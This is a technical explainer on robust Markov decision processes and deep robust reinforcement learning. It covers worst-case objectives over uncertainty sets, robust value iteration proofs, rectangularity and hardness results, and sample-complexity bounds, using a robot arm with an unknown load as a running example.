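# Robust MDP theory and deep robust reinforcement learning: what is proved and what trained policies deliver

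## Robust decision problems, robust policies and trained networks

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of control rules that keep working when a system behaves differently from the model that produced them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most training takes place in a simulator because training on a real machine is expensive and can be dangerous, but simulators never match their machines exactly. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, list sensor noise, action delays, friction and mass as simulator settings that can differ from those of the real robot.

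Two bodies of work deal with this mismatch. The theory of robust Markov decision processes has theorems that guarantee a minimum level of performance when a problem is small enough to solve exactly. Deep robust reinforcement learning trains neural networks on problems far too large for that. The deep methods often use the theory's formula and are called "robust" for that reason, but the theorems do not automatically apply to them.

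### A decision problem with known dynamics

A robot arm may have to carry a load of unknown weight along a fixed path. Such cases are common. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), for example, mentions robotic manipulators whose dynamics change with the object they grasp.

At each time step the controller reads the angles and speeds of the joints and sets the motor torques. The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the angles and speeds), actions (the torques), a reward for each step (for example, one point whenever the gripper is within a centimetre of the path) and a transition kernel, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. The process is "Markov" because those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.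 The load's mass affects the kernel, since the same torque moves a heavy load less than a light one.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the current state alone or on everything observed so far, and it may involve chance. The usual score for a policy $\pi$ under a kernel $P$ is its discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned at once, and an arm that earned a point at every step would have a return of 100. The value function gives the expected discounted return from each possible starting state.

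Nearly all solution methods rest on the Bellman equation, which Grand-Clément (2026) derives in detail in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Under this equation, the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. If the kernel is known and the states fit in a table, a computer can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly as an update. The results converge to the right values because the update is a contraction, which means each pass shrinks the error by a fixed factor.

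### From one kernel to a set of kernels

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with a set of kernels, called the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. If the arm's load can weigh anywhere between 1 and 3 kg, $\mathcal{P}$ contains one kernel for each mass in that range. When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the set usually surrounds an estimated kernel. In Grand-Clément's simplest example, each estimated transition probability may be wrong by up to some $\epsilon$, which the analyst can adjust to how many times each transition was observed.

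The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the set. Solving the robust MDP means finding the policy whose robust value is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The policy with the best worst case may not be the best at the nominal load or on average. Suppose policy A earns 90 points with a load of 1 kg, 95 with 2 kg and 40 with 3 kg, while policy B earns 72, 75 and 70. An engineer who tuned the controller for a nominal load of 2 kg would pick A. An engineer who averaged over the three loads would also pick A, which averages 75 against about 72 for B. Domain randomisation, which trains on loads drawn at random, optimises this kind of average. The robust criterion favours B because its worst score is 70, compared with 40 for A.

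Researchers often describe the minimisation as the move of an opponent, "nature". The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions to raise the return and nature picks transition probabilities to lower it. Under static uncertainty, one unknown kernel holds for the whole episode, as with a block of metal clamped in the gripper. Under time-varying uncertainty, the kernel may change at every step, as it might with a half-full tank of water. Nature can still keep the kernel fixed in the time-varying case, so the robust value there is never higher than under static uncertainty. Nilim and El Ghaoui use this ordering in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They build the uncertainty set from data assuming a fixed kernel, then solve the easier time-varying problem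 as a cautious bound on the static one.

With a fixed unknown kernel, memory can greatly improve a policy's worst-case return. Grand-Clément gives a small example in which one of two actions leads to a good state, which gives one point, and the other to a bad state, which gives none. The process then returns to the start. Which action is good is unknown in advance but never changes. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses at random every time and has a worst-case return of about 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once, observes the result and then always takes the good action has a worst-case return of about 4.29. Knowing the good action from the start would give 4.74. Similarly, the arm's first few movements reveal the mass of the load, but a controller that reads only the current angles and speeds cannot use that information. The meaning of "the optimal robust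 policy" therefore depends on whether the policy may have a memory.

Robust MDPs in their present form come from Iyengar (2005) and, independently, from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). The idea of planning against a set of transition probabilities is older, and Grand-Clément traces it to 1973.

### How deep reinforcement learning produces a policy

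The state of a robot arm with six joints consists of twelve numbers, six angles and six speeds. Dividing each into 20 levels gives $20^{12}$ states, or about four million billion, which is too many for any computer to fill in a table with an entry for each. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters.

A common design uses two networks. The policy network, or actor, maps a state to an action. The critic maps a state and an action to an estimate of the return from there on. Training begins by running the actor in the simulator and storing every transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The program then draws a small random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each one. The target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next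 state and the action the actor would take there. Many programs compute that estimate with a slowly updated copy of the critic, which steadies the target. A gradient step, meaning a small change of the parameters in the direction that most reduces an error, moves the critic's estimates towards the targets. A second gradient step changes the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic. The actor then collects more transitions, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps, after which the actor's current parameters define the policy.

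The critic's target is still based on the Bellman equation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a guiding equation for deep reinforcement learning, with function approximation, random samples and estimated targets in place of exact tables. These substitutions remove the conditions under which the tabular update is known to converge. The target depends on the same network that is being trained, so an error in the critic can affect later targets. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) explains that the actor and critic also affect each other. The critic guides the actor, while the actor's choices enter the critic's targets and determine the data both networks learn from. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists assuming that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a standard pitfall.

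Robust versions keep most of this setup but change part of it, for example by varying the simulator during training or making the critic's targets more pessimistic.

### Four things that "robust" can describe

In the literature, "robust" may describe an objective, the exact optimal policy for that objective, an algorithm proved to approach that policy, or the network that a training run returns. The arm shows how much claims about these four can differ.

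"The controller was designed for the worst case over loads of 1 to 3 kg" is a claim about the objective, and no controller's return can be inferred from it. One can dispute the choice of objective, for instance because 3 kg loads are so rare that the average would be a better aim. One can also prove results about the objective. For example, Grand-Clément shows that with finitely many states and actions, an optimal robust policy exists for every non-empty uncertainty set, provided that policies may depend on history. This is an objective-level guarantee, meaning a statement about the exact optimum of the robust objective. The proof gives no practical method for finding the policy.

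Suppose now that 70 is the highest robust value any policy can reach. Then the optimal robust policy earns at least 70 with every load from 1 to 3 kg, because its return under any kernel in the set is at least its minimum over the set, which is 70. This too is an objective-level guarantee. It applies to the optimal policy and does not automatically extend to a policy that resembles it or that was produced by trying to find it.

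A theorem about an algorithm closes part of that gap. Panaganti and Kalathil's procedure samples a number of next states for every state and action, estimates the kernel from them, places an uncertainty set around the estimate and repeats a worst-case version of the Bellman update. They prove that with enough samples and enough repetitions, the robust value of the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from every starting state, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The user chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and smaller values require more samples. For an arm with a coarse grid of states, such a theorem could support the claim that at least 95 runs in 100, on average, will return a controller with a worst case of 69 or better. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a simulator that can start from any of them, and an uncertainty set of a form the proof covers.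 It does not apply if a programmer replaces the table of values with a network, because that is a different algorithm.

The remaining claim is about the network itself: "this controller, with these parameters, earns at least 70 with every load from 1 to 3 kg." Nothing in the previous three paragraphs implies it. Panaganti and Kalathil remark that earlier deep robust methods were empirical and offered no theoretical guarantees for the learned policies. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same max-min formula and tests 17 robust methods under 273 configurations of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew, and the kind of disturbance a method was meant to handle did not reliably predict where it did well. The objective a network was trained for is therefore weak evidence of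 what the network can withstand, although these results do not show that the objectives are wrong.

Direct evidence about a network comes from tests or policy-level guarantees. In a test, an engineer can run the controller with loads of 1, 2 and 3 kg and record the returns. Apart from sampling error, the lowest return is an upper bound on the robust value, since the controller may do worse at an untested load such as 2.6 kg. More tests can reduce this upper bound but can never establish a lower one. A policy-level guarantee is a proved lower bound on the robust value of one given policy, however that policy was obtained.

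Suilen and colleagues describe how to compute the robust value of a fixed policy for a finite problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, meaning that nature can choose the worst kernel separately for each state and action. The calculation repeats the worst-case update, using the policy's own actions instead of the best ones. It does not depend on how the policy was produced, so it would work for a neural network as well as for a table. The arm's problem is neither finite nor rectangular, because its states are continuous and a single mass affects all of them at once. A proof about the arm's controller would therefore need other methods.

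Objective-level and policy-level guarantees cannot replace each other. If the best achievable worst case is 70, a trained network's worst case may still be 20. Proving that the network's worst case is at least 50 doesn't show whether some other controller could reach 70.

### The true kernel must lie in the set

A guarantee of either kind holds for the real system only if the true dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. Nilim and El Ghaoui state this condition in their conclusion, where they say their solutions tolerate arbitrary changes of the transition probabilities "within given sets". If a controller has a proved worst case of 70 for loads of 1 to 3 kg, the proof doesn't show whether it will handle 3.5 kg well or drop the load. The condition can fail even with a 2 kg load, because if the set varies only the mass and the real arm has a worn, stiff joint, the true kernel is outside the set.

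When the set is estimated from data, it contains the true kernel only with some probability. In an exercise, Grand-Clément asks for a proof that the optimal robust policy is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case value on the true system as the set is to contain the true kernel. The earlier one-line argument applies whenever the set contains that kernel. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, applies this idea by using past observations to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, then finding the policy with the best worst case over that region. With confidence of at least $1-\beta$, the policy meets or exceeds its computed value. This confidence is for the system that generated the observations, so it no longer applies to the arm if the joint has worn since then.

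Widening the uncertainty set makes it more likely to contain the true kernel, but it can only lower the robust value or leave it unchanged, because the minimum is then taken over more kernels. If the arm's load range went up to 5 kg, the best worst-case policy might have to move slowly with every load, including the 2 kg loads that make up most of its work.

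## What is proved when a robust decision problem is solved exactly

Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that almost the same method that solves an ordinary MDP also solves a robust one if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Researchers now call the sets in these proofs sa-rectangular, because the transition probabilities can vary separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, in which the probabilities vary separately across states but may depend on each other across actions in the same state. These results concern problems with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and an uncertainty set whose worst member a computer can find. The proofs are short, and it is easy to see where they use each assumption.

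### The robust Bellman operator

The calculation works on a table $v$ with one number for each state, which serves as a guess at the best worst-case return from that state. The robust Bellman operator $T$ takes one table and produces another. For an sa-rectangular set, write $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ for the next-state distributions that the set allows after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$Tv(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

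For each action, a robust Bellman update adds the expected reward for the next step to the discounted value of the state that follows, and takes the minimum of this sum over the allowed distributions. The agent takes the action whose minimum is highest. An ordinary Bellman update has the same form without the minimum.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has two actions, each leading to a state worth 10 if it succeeds and a state worth 0 if it fails. Action A succeeds with probability 0.9 under the nominal kernel, but the uncertainty set allows any probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Action B is known to succeed with probability 0.75. At the nominal kernel, A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and B is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75, so an ordinary solver picks A. In the worst case, A is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 and B is worth 6.75, so the robust operator picks B and enters 6.75 in the value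 table. The agent gives up 1.35 at the nominal kernel to gain 0.45 in the worst case.

With an s-rectangular set the agent may do better by choosing its action at random, so the operator has to maximise over the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ of the actions:

$$Tv(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'|a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the allowed combinations of distributions in state $s$, with one distribution for each action. Grand-Clément gives an example with a discount factor of 0.5, in which an agent keeps trying to leave its starting state until it succeeds. Leaving by the first action is worth 1 and leaving by the second is worth 2. The first action works with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be any value from 0 to 1. If the agent always uses the same action, its worst-case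 return is 0, because some value of $p$ makes that action fail every time. The best policy uses the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73, and has a worst-case return of about 0.85. With an sa-rectangular set, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

### Why repeated updates converge

Take two tables, $v$ and $w$, that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Fix an action and a next-state distribution. Because probabilities add up to 1, replacing $w$ by $v$ changes the expected value of the next state by at most $d$, and discounting reduces that to $\gamma d$. The rewards stay the same. Since this limit holds for every distribution, the minimum over distributions also changes by at most $\gamma d$. The same goes for the maximum over actions, whether or not the agent randomises. In symbols,

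$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest absolute difference over all states. The operator is therefore a contraction. Repeating it from any starting table leads to the same table $v^*$, the fixed point, which satisfies $Tv^*=v^*$.

This argument doesn't use rectangularity. Grand-Clément states the result for any compact uncertainty set, which for finite problems means any set that contains its own boundary. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that the program has found the robust value. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that, for a general set, the value it converges to can differ from the robust value.

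### Why the fixed point is the best robust value

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in $Tv^*$. Suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$ for one step from state $s$ and then collects $v^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the state it reaches. The expected value of doing this, with $v^*(s')$ discounted by $\gamma$, is at least $v^*(s)$ under every kernel in the set, because $v^*(s)$ is the minimum of that value over the kernels. The same argument applies at each later step, so following $\pi^*$ for $k$ steps and then collecting $v^*$ at the state reached, discounted by $\gamma^k$, also has a value of at least $v^*(s)$. The discounted final value goes to zero as $k$ grows, so $\pi^*$ itself has a value of at least $v^*(s)$ under every kernel in the set.

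The remaining step is to show that no policy has a higher robust value. Let $P^*$ be the kernel that uses, for each state and action, a distribution attaining the minimum in $Tv^*$. Under $P^*$, the best action in state $s$ is worth $v^*(s)$, so $v^*$ satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that kernel. It is therefore the highest return that any policy, with or without memory, can earn under $P^*$. If $P^*$ belongs to the uncertainty set, a policy's worst case can be no better than its return under $P^*$, so no policy has a robust value above $v^*$.

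The set contains $P^*$ because it is rectangular. The pieces of $P^*$ come from separate minimisations, and a rectangular set allows every combination of such pieces. For the robot arm, the worst load might be 3 kg in one posture and 1 kg in another. $P^*$ would then describe a load whose mass changes with the posture, and a set with one kernel for each fixed mass doesn't contain such a kernel.

An s-rectangular set must also be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Nature then has a choice in each state under which no action is worth more than $v^*(s)$. In the previous section's example of the value of memory, the set is not convex. It contains only two kernels, one for each action that might be the good one. The fixed point is 2.37, so value iteration finds the best policy without memory and misses the one with memory, which reaches 4.29. Making the set convex would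 add a kernel under which each action leads to the good state half the time. Memory is useless under that kernel, so no policy could earn more than 2.37, and the fixed point would be the best robust value.

The proof also gives a way to check that a policy is optimal. The highest return that a policy can guarantee across the set is at most the best return under any single kernel in the set, and at least the robust value of any single policy. If a kernel's best return equals a policy's robust value, that policy is optimal. In the example with actions A and B, the best return under the kernel that gives A a success probability of 0.7 is 6.75, which is also the robust value of taking B, so taking B is optimal.

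*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) builds an algorithm on this equality. The algorithm keeps a list of kernels and solves an ordinary MDP for each. It then scores every action by its lowest optimal value over the list, takes the best-scoring actions as its candidate policy and searches the whole uncertainty set for the kernel that is worst for that policy. If the policy's return under that kernel equals its score, the limits are equal and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the new kernel to the list. The scores never rise as the list grows, so they converge, but Zouitine and colleagues note that they may converge to something other than the robust value.

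### How many updates are enough

Robust value iteration starts from any table and applies $T$ repeatedly. After $k$ passes, the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, all returns lie between 0 and 100, so a table of zeros is wrong by at most 100. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires $0.99^k\le 0.0001$, which takes 917 passes. The same reduction takes 88 passes with a discount factor of 0.9 and 9,206 with 0.999.

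A program can also check its progress without a bound on the initial error. Suppose one more pass changes no entry of the table $v$ by more than $\delta$. Then

$$\|v^*-v\|_\infty\le\|Tv^*-Tv\|_\infty+\|Tv-v\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v^*-v\|_\infty+\delta,$$

and rearranging shows that the error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee an error of 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99, the program has to continue until no entry changes by more than 0.0001. If it stops as soon as the changes fall below 0.01, the error may still be as large as 1. When the first pass changes no entry by more than 1, Grand-Clément's bound implies that the stricter test succeeds after at most 922 passes.

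The computing time for a pass depends mostly on the inner minimum, which the program has to find for every state and action. With a short list of candidate distributions, it can try them all. For sets that contain every distribution within some distance of an estimate, Iyengar gave special procedures for several distance measures, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. An s-rectangular set requires a joint max-min calculation in each state, which takes more work but is still tractable for many convex sets.

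Linear programming, another standard method for ordinary MDPs, carries over less well. The robust operator combines a maximum with a minimum, so the natural optimisation problem is no longer convex. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for sa-rectangular sets with flat sides, but it needs separate variables for every deterministic policy. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10}$ such policies, more than a million.

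### What an inexact table costs

The user wants a policy, and the usual way to get one is to act greedily, that is, to take in each state the action that the operator picks for the current table. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the table over all states. From every starting state, the robust value of the greedy policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

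To see why, let $L$ be the policy's largest shortfall and $T^\pi$ the worst-case update that uses the policy's own actions. The policy is greedy for the current table $v$, so $T^\pi v=Tv$. Replacing $v^*$ by $v$ inside $T$ changes the result by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Replacing $v$ by the policy's own robust value inside $T^\pi$ changes the result by at most $\gamma(\varepsilon+L)$, since those two tables differ by at most $\varepsilon+L$. Hence $L\le 2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma L$, which gives the bound. The factor of 2 arises because the table's values may be too high for the action taken and too low for the best one. The division by $1-\gamma$ allows for the same mistake at every step.

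With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss can be as large as 19.8, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. A small error in the table can therefore correspond to a much worse policy. After the 917 passes that reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98.

The bound depends on the largest error over all states, so it can be large even when the average error is small. Suppose a table has a million entries, all exact except one that is wrong by 5. The average error is 0.000005, but $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the bound is 990, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. The bad entry may matter little if the agent never gets near that state. But it may matter a great deal, because the maximum draws the agent to states whose values in the table are too high, and the minimum draws nature to states whose values are too low.

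An error in the inner minimum can also lead to the wrong choice. In the example with A and B, suppose the search for A's worst distribution stops at a success probability of about 0.756 instead of 0.7. The program then calculates A's worst case as 6.8, when it is actually 6.3. B's worst case is 6.75, so the program chooses A and reports a guarantee of 6.8, although A's true worst case is 0.45 lower than B's. An incomplete search can err only by overestimating the worst case, because the true minimum is never higher than the lowest value found so far. If some other fault had put A's worst case 0.5 too low, at 5.8, the program would have chosen B, as it would with the exact value, and correctly reported a guarantee of 6.75.

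Solving the problem exactly removes such errors when the problem is small and the uncertainty set is known. Estimating the dynamics from samples adds another error. Li and colleagues explain that projecting the values onto a limited family of functions after each update can also make the update lose its contraction property.

### Fixed and changing kernels

The guarantee for $\pi^*$ holds even if nature changes the kernel at every step, because the proof bounds each step separately. Whether allowing these changes lowers the best robust value depends on the uncertainty set and the policies allowed.

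Suppose first that the policy is fixed and stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state, and that the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. Nature then faces an MDP of its own, in which its action in state $s$ is a member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ and its aim is to minimize the return. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit to a state, and for nature such a policy is a single fixed kernel. Nature therefore gains nothing by changing the kernel over time, so the policy has the same robust value under static and time-varying uncertainty.

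The best stationary policy is therefore also the same in both cases. Zouitine and colleagues credit this equivalence to Iyengar. They warn that it does not extend to the general static problem, where the best policy may be non-stationary and is NP-hard to find.

In the example with two kernels, letting the kernel change lowers the worst-case return of the policy with memory from 4.29 to 0.45, because nature can swap the two actions after the policy's first try and the policy then chooses wrongly forever. Choosing at random every time still guarantees 2.37, the best possible worst case when the kernel can change. Solving the time-varying problem when the dynamics are known to be fixed therefore lowers the guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37, and wrongly assuming that they are fixed risks a return of 0.45.

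Memory makes no such difference if the set is sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex. The kernel $P^*$ is then a fixed member of the set, and no policy can achieve more than $v^*$ under it. Static and time-varying uncertainty therefore give the same best robust value, even when policies can use the whole history.

### When one parameter affects several states or actions

An uncertainty set like the arm's, in which one unknown mass affects every state, is coupled, meaning that fixing the kernel in one state largely determines it in the others. With such a set, even evaluating one given policy is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method for all such evaluations would give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Li and colleagues note that this holds even with finitely many states and an uncertainty set described by linear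 constraints.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that turns a puzzle about graphs into a robust evaluation. Given $n$ points joined by arrows, the puzzle is to decide whether a round trip along the arrows can visit every point exactly once. In the corresponding MDP, the points are the states, the agent has only one action, and it earns a reward of 1 each time it is in the starting state. Nature chooses the probability of following each arrow, but the probabilities of all arrows into a state must also add up to 1, which couples the states. Nature can keep the return low only by delaying the agent's visits to the start. The lowest return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when a complete round trip exists and is higher otherwise, so computing the robust value would solve the puzzle. With four states and a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest return is about 2.91 if a complete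 round trip exists and about 5.26 if the arrows allow only two separate loops of two states each.

This hardness applies to the whole class of problems, and individual cases may be easy. If the arm's load can weigh only 1, 2 or 3 kg, the set has three kernels, and evaluating a stationary policy takes three ordinary evaluations. But according to the notes, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even with two kernels.

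Value iteration still converges on a coupled set, but $T$ minimises separately in each state, so in effect it ignores the coupling. Grand-Clément proves that the fixed point gives the best robust value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull is s-rectangular. For particular rewards, the fixed point may give the best robust value even without this condition.

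One of his examples shows how they can differ. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and a single number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states. In the first state, the agent's best action earns a point with probability $1-p$. In the second, the agent can decline a bet and get nothing, or accept it, winning a point with probability $p$ and losing one otherwise. The worst case is $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, so the fixed point is 0 in both.

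If a fair coin decides where the agent starts, accepting the bet half the time gives a worst-case return of 0.25, compared with 0 for always declining, because the bet does well for exactly those values of $p$ that are bad in the first state. If the agent is certain to start in the second state, it should always decline. The best policy for a coupled set can therefore depend on how likely each starting state is, whereas a convex s-rectangular set has one policy that is best for every starting distribution.

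The usual workaround is to enlarge the coupled set until it is rectangular. The guarantee remains valid because the larger set contains the original. Li and colleagues describe such a set for a finite list of kernels, in which the mixture of listed kernels can be chosen separately for each state. For the arm, this set would include a load that weighs 1 kg in one posture and 3 kg in the next.

The resulting bound can be much too pessimistic. Suppose one action succeeds with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that picks each action half the time succeeds with probability $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$, whatever $p$ is. An sa-rectangular enlargement removes the link between the actions, so both can succeed with probability only 0.3 at once, and the guaranteed success rate drops to 0.3.

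The enlargement can also lead to a worse policy. Every policy has a worst case of 0.3 on the larger set, so a solver may return one that always takes the first action instead of the fair coin. The worst case of that policy is also 0.3 on the original set. Because the link is between actions in a single state, the s-rectangular operator would preserve it and find the value 0.5, but it cannot preserve a link between states.

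For one family of sets there is a limit on how far the robust value can fall below the best return under the true kernel. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, study sets that contain every next-state distribution within a radius $\rho$ of an estimate. They measure the radius in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the true kernel lies in the set, the gap between the two values is at most

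$$\frac{2L_r\,\rho\,(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

The constants $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how quickly the reward and the true next-state distribution can change, and the bound requires $\gamma L_P$ to be less than 1. The gap grows at most in proportion to the radius, and the state's dimension does not appear in the formula.

Neufeld and Sester illustrate the result with a game in which a player repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last. With a discount factor of 0.45 and a correct estimate of the coins, which removes the factor of 2, the gap is at most about 2.6 times the radius. The bound is much weaker for longer horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$ and both constants equal to 1, it allows a gap of up to 39,800 times the radius. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the bound is then useful only if the radius is below about 0.0025.

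## What is proved when the dynamics are estimated from data

Solving a robust MDP exactly requires the nominal kernel, but a program often has only samples from it. Procedures like Panaganti and Kalathil's therefore estimate the kernel and return a policy that is nearly optimal for the estimated problem. A finite-sample theorem bounds how far that policy can be from optimal on the real problem, where the uncertainty set surrounds the true nominal kernel.

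With enough samples, the loss is at most the chosen $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability of failure. That probability is over the draw of the samples, so the theorem doesn't show whether a particular run failed.

Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, base their proof on a short argument. Suppose the estimated problem gives the robust value of every policy with an error of at most $e$. The best policy's estimated value is then at most $e$ below its true value. The returned policy has an estimated value at least as high, and its true value is at most $e$ below that estimate. Its true robust value is therefore at most $2e$ below that of the best policy. The error has to be small for all policies at once because the program picks the policy with the highest estimated value, which may be one whose value the samples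 happen to overestimate.

### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on how the uncertainty set measures distance. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The χ² divergence sums the squared differences, each divided by the nominal probability. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares its bounds with earlier ones. The table gives the total number of samples that suffices for sa-rectangular sets of radius $\sigma$, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

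| Result | Total variation | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | $\frac{S^2A}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{S^2A(1+\sigma)^2}{(\sqrt{1+\sigma}-1)^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | $\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{S^2A(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Shi and colleagues | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
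| Ordinary MDP | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ |

Panaganti and Kalathil give their constants, so one can put numbers in. For total variation, the number of samples for each state and action is

$$N=\frac{72\gamma^2S}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{144\gamma SA}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Take 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability of 95%. Returns then lie between 0 and 10. For $\varepsilon=1$, the formula requires about 1.1 billion samples per state and action, or 450 billion in all. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need about five days. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same relative accuracy ($\varepsilon=10$ on a scale of 0 to 100), the total is 61 trillion and the simulator would run for almost two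 years.

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. Panaganti and Kalathil's proof controls the error for all possible value tables at once, which puts an extra factor of $S$ in their sample bound, and they left open whether that factor is necessary. Shi and colleagues showed that it is not. In the first example, with a radius of 0.2, their bound is 2,000 times smaller than the older one, ignoring constants. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for total variation, so no method can do substantially better on every problem.

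The "price" in their title is the number of extra samples that robustness requires. Total variation sets require no extra samples, and those with a radius $\sigma$ above $1-\gamma$ need fewer samples than an ordinary MDP. Nature can move a fraction $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state at every step, so an advantage over that state lasts only about $1/\sigma$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.2, the robust values of any two states differ by at most about 5, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. When values span a narrower range, their average can be estimated accurately from fewer samples. Although this makes the policy easier to learn, its guaranteed return may be much lower.

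Shi and colleagues prove that with a χ² set of radius about 1, learning takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as in an ordinary MDP, or 10 times as many at a discount factor of 0.9. Rare outcomes matter more with these sets because nature can raise an outcome's nominal probability $p$ to $p+\sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$, as long as this is at most 1. With a radius of $\sigma = 1$, an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 steps can become one that occurs about once in 100, and a small sample may not contain it.

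Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, at first seemed much worse. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound for them contains a factor that exceeds $e^{2/(1-\gamma)}$, or 480 million at a discount factor of 0.9. Yang and colleagues replaced this exponential with $1/\underline{p}^2$, where $\underline{p}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. They also gave the first bounds for s-rectangular sets. These are larger than the bounds for (s,a)-rectangular sets by a factor of $A$ for total variation and $A^2$ for χ², because optimal policies may randomise, so the proof has to cover more policies. As upper bounds, they don't prove that s-rectangular problems are harder to learn.

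### Why a worst case is harder to estimate than an average

All these procedures store an estimated kernel, a table with $S^2A$ entries, whereas deep reinforcement learning works from individual transitions. In an ordinary problem, the value of one observed next state is an unbiased estimate of the expected value of the next state. A worst-case value has no such simple estimate, because the samples come from the nominal kernel and the minimum is over other kernels.

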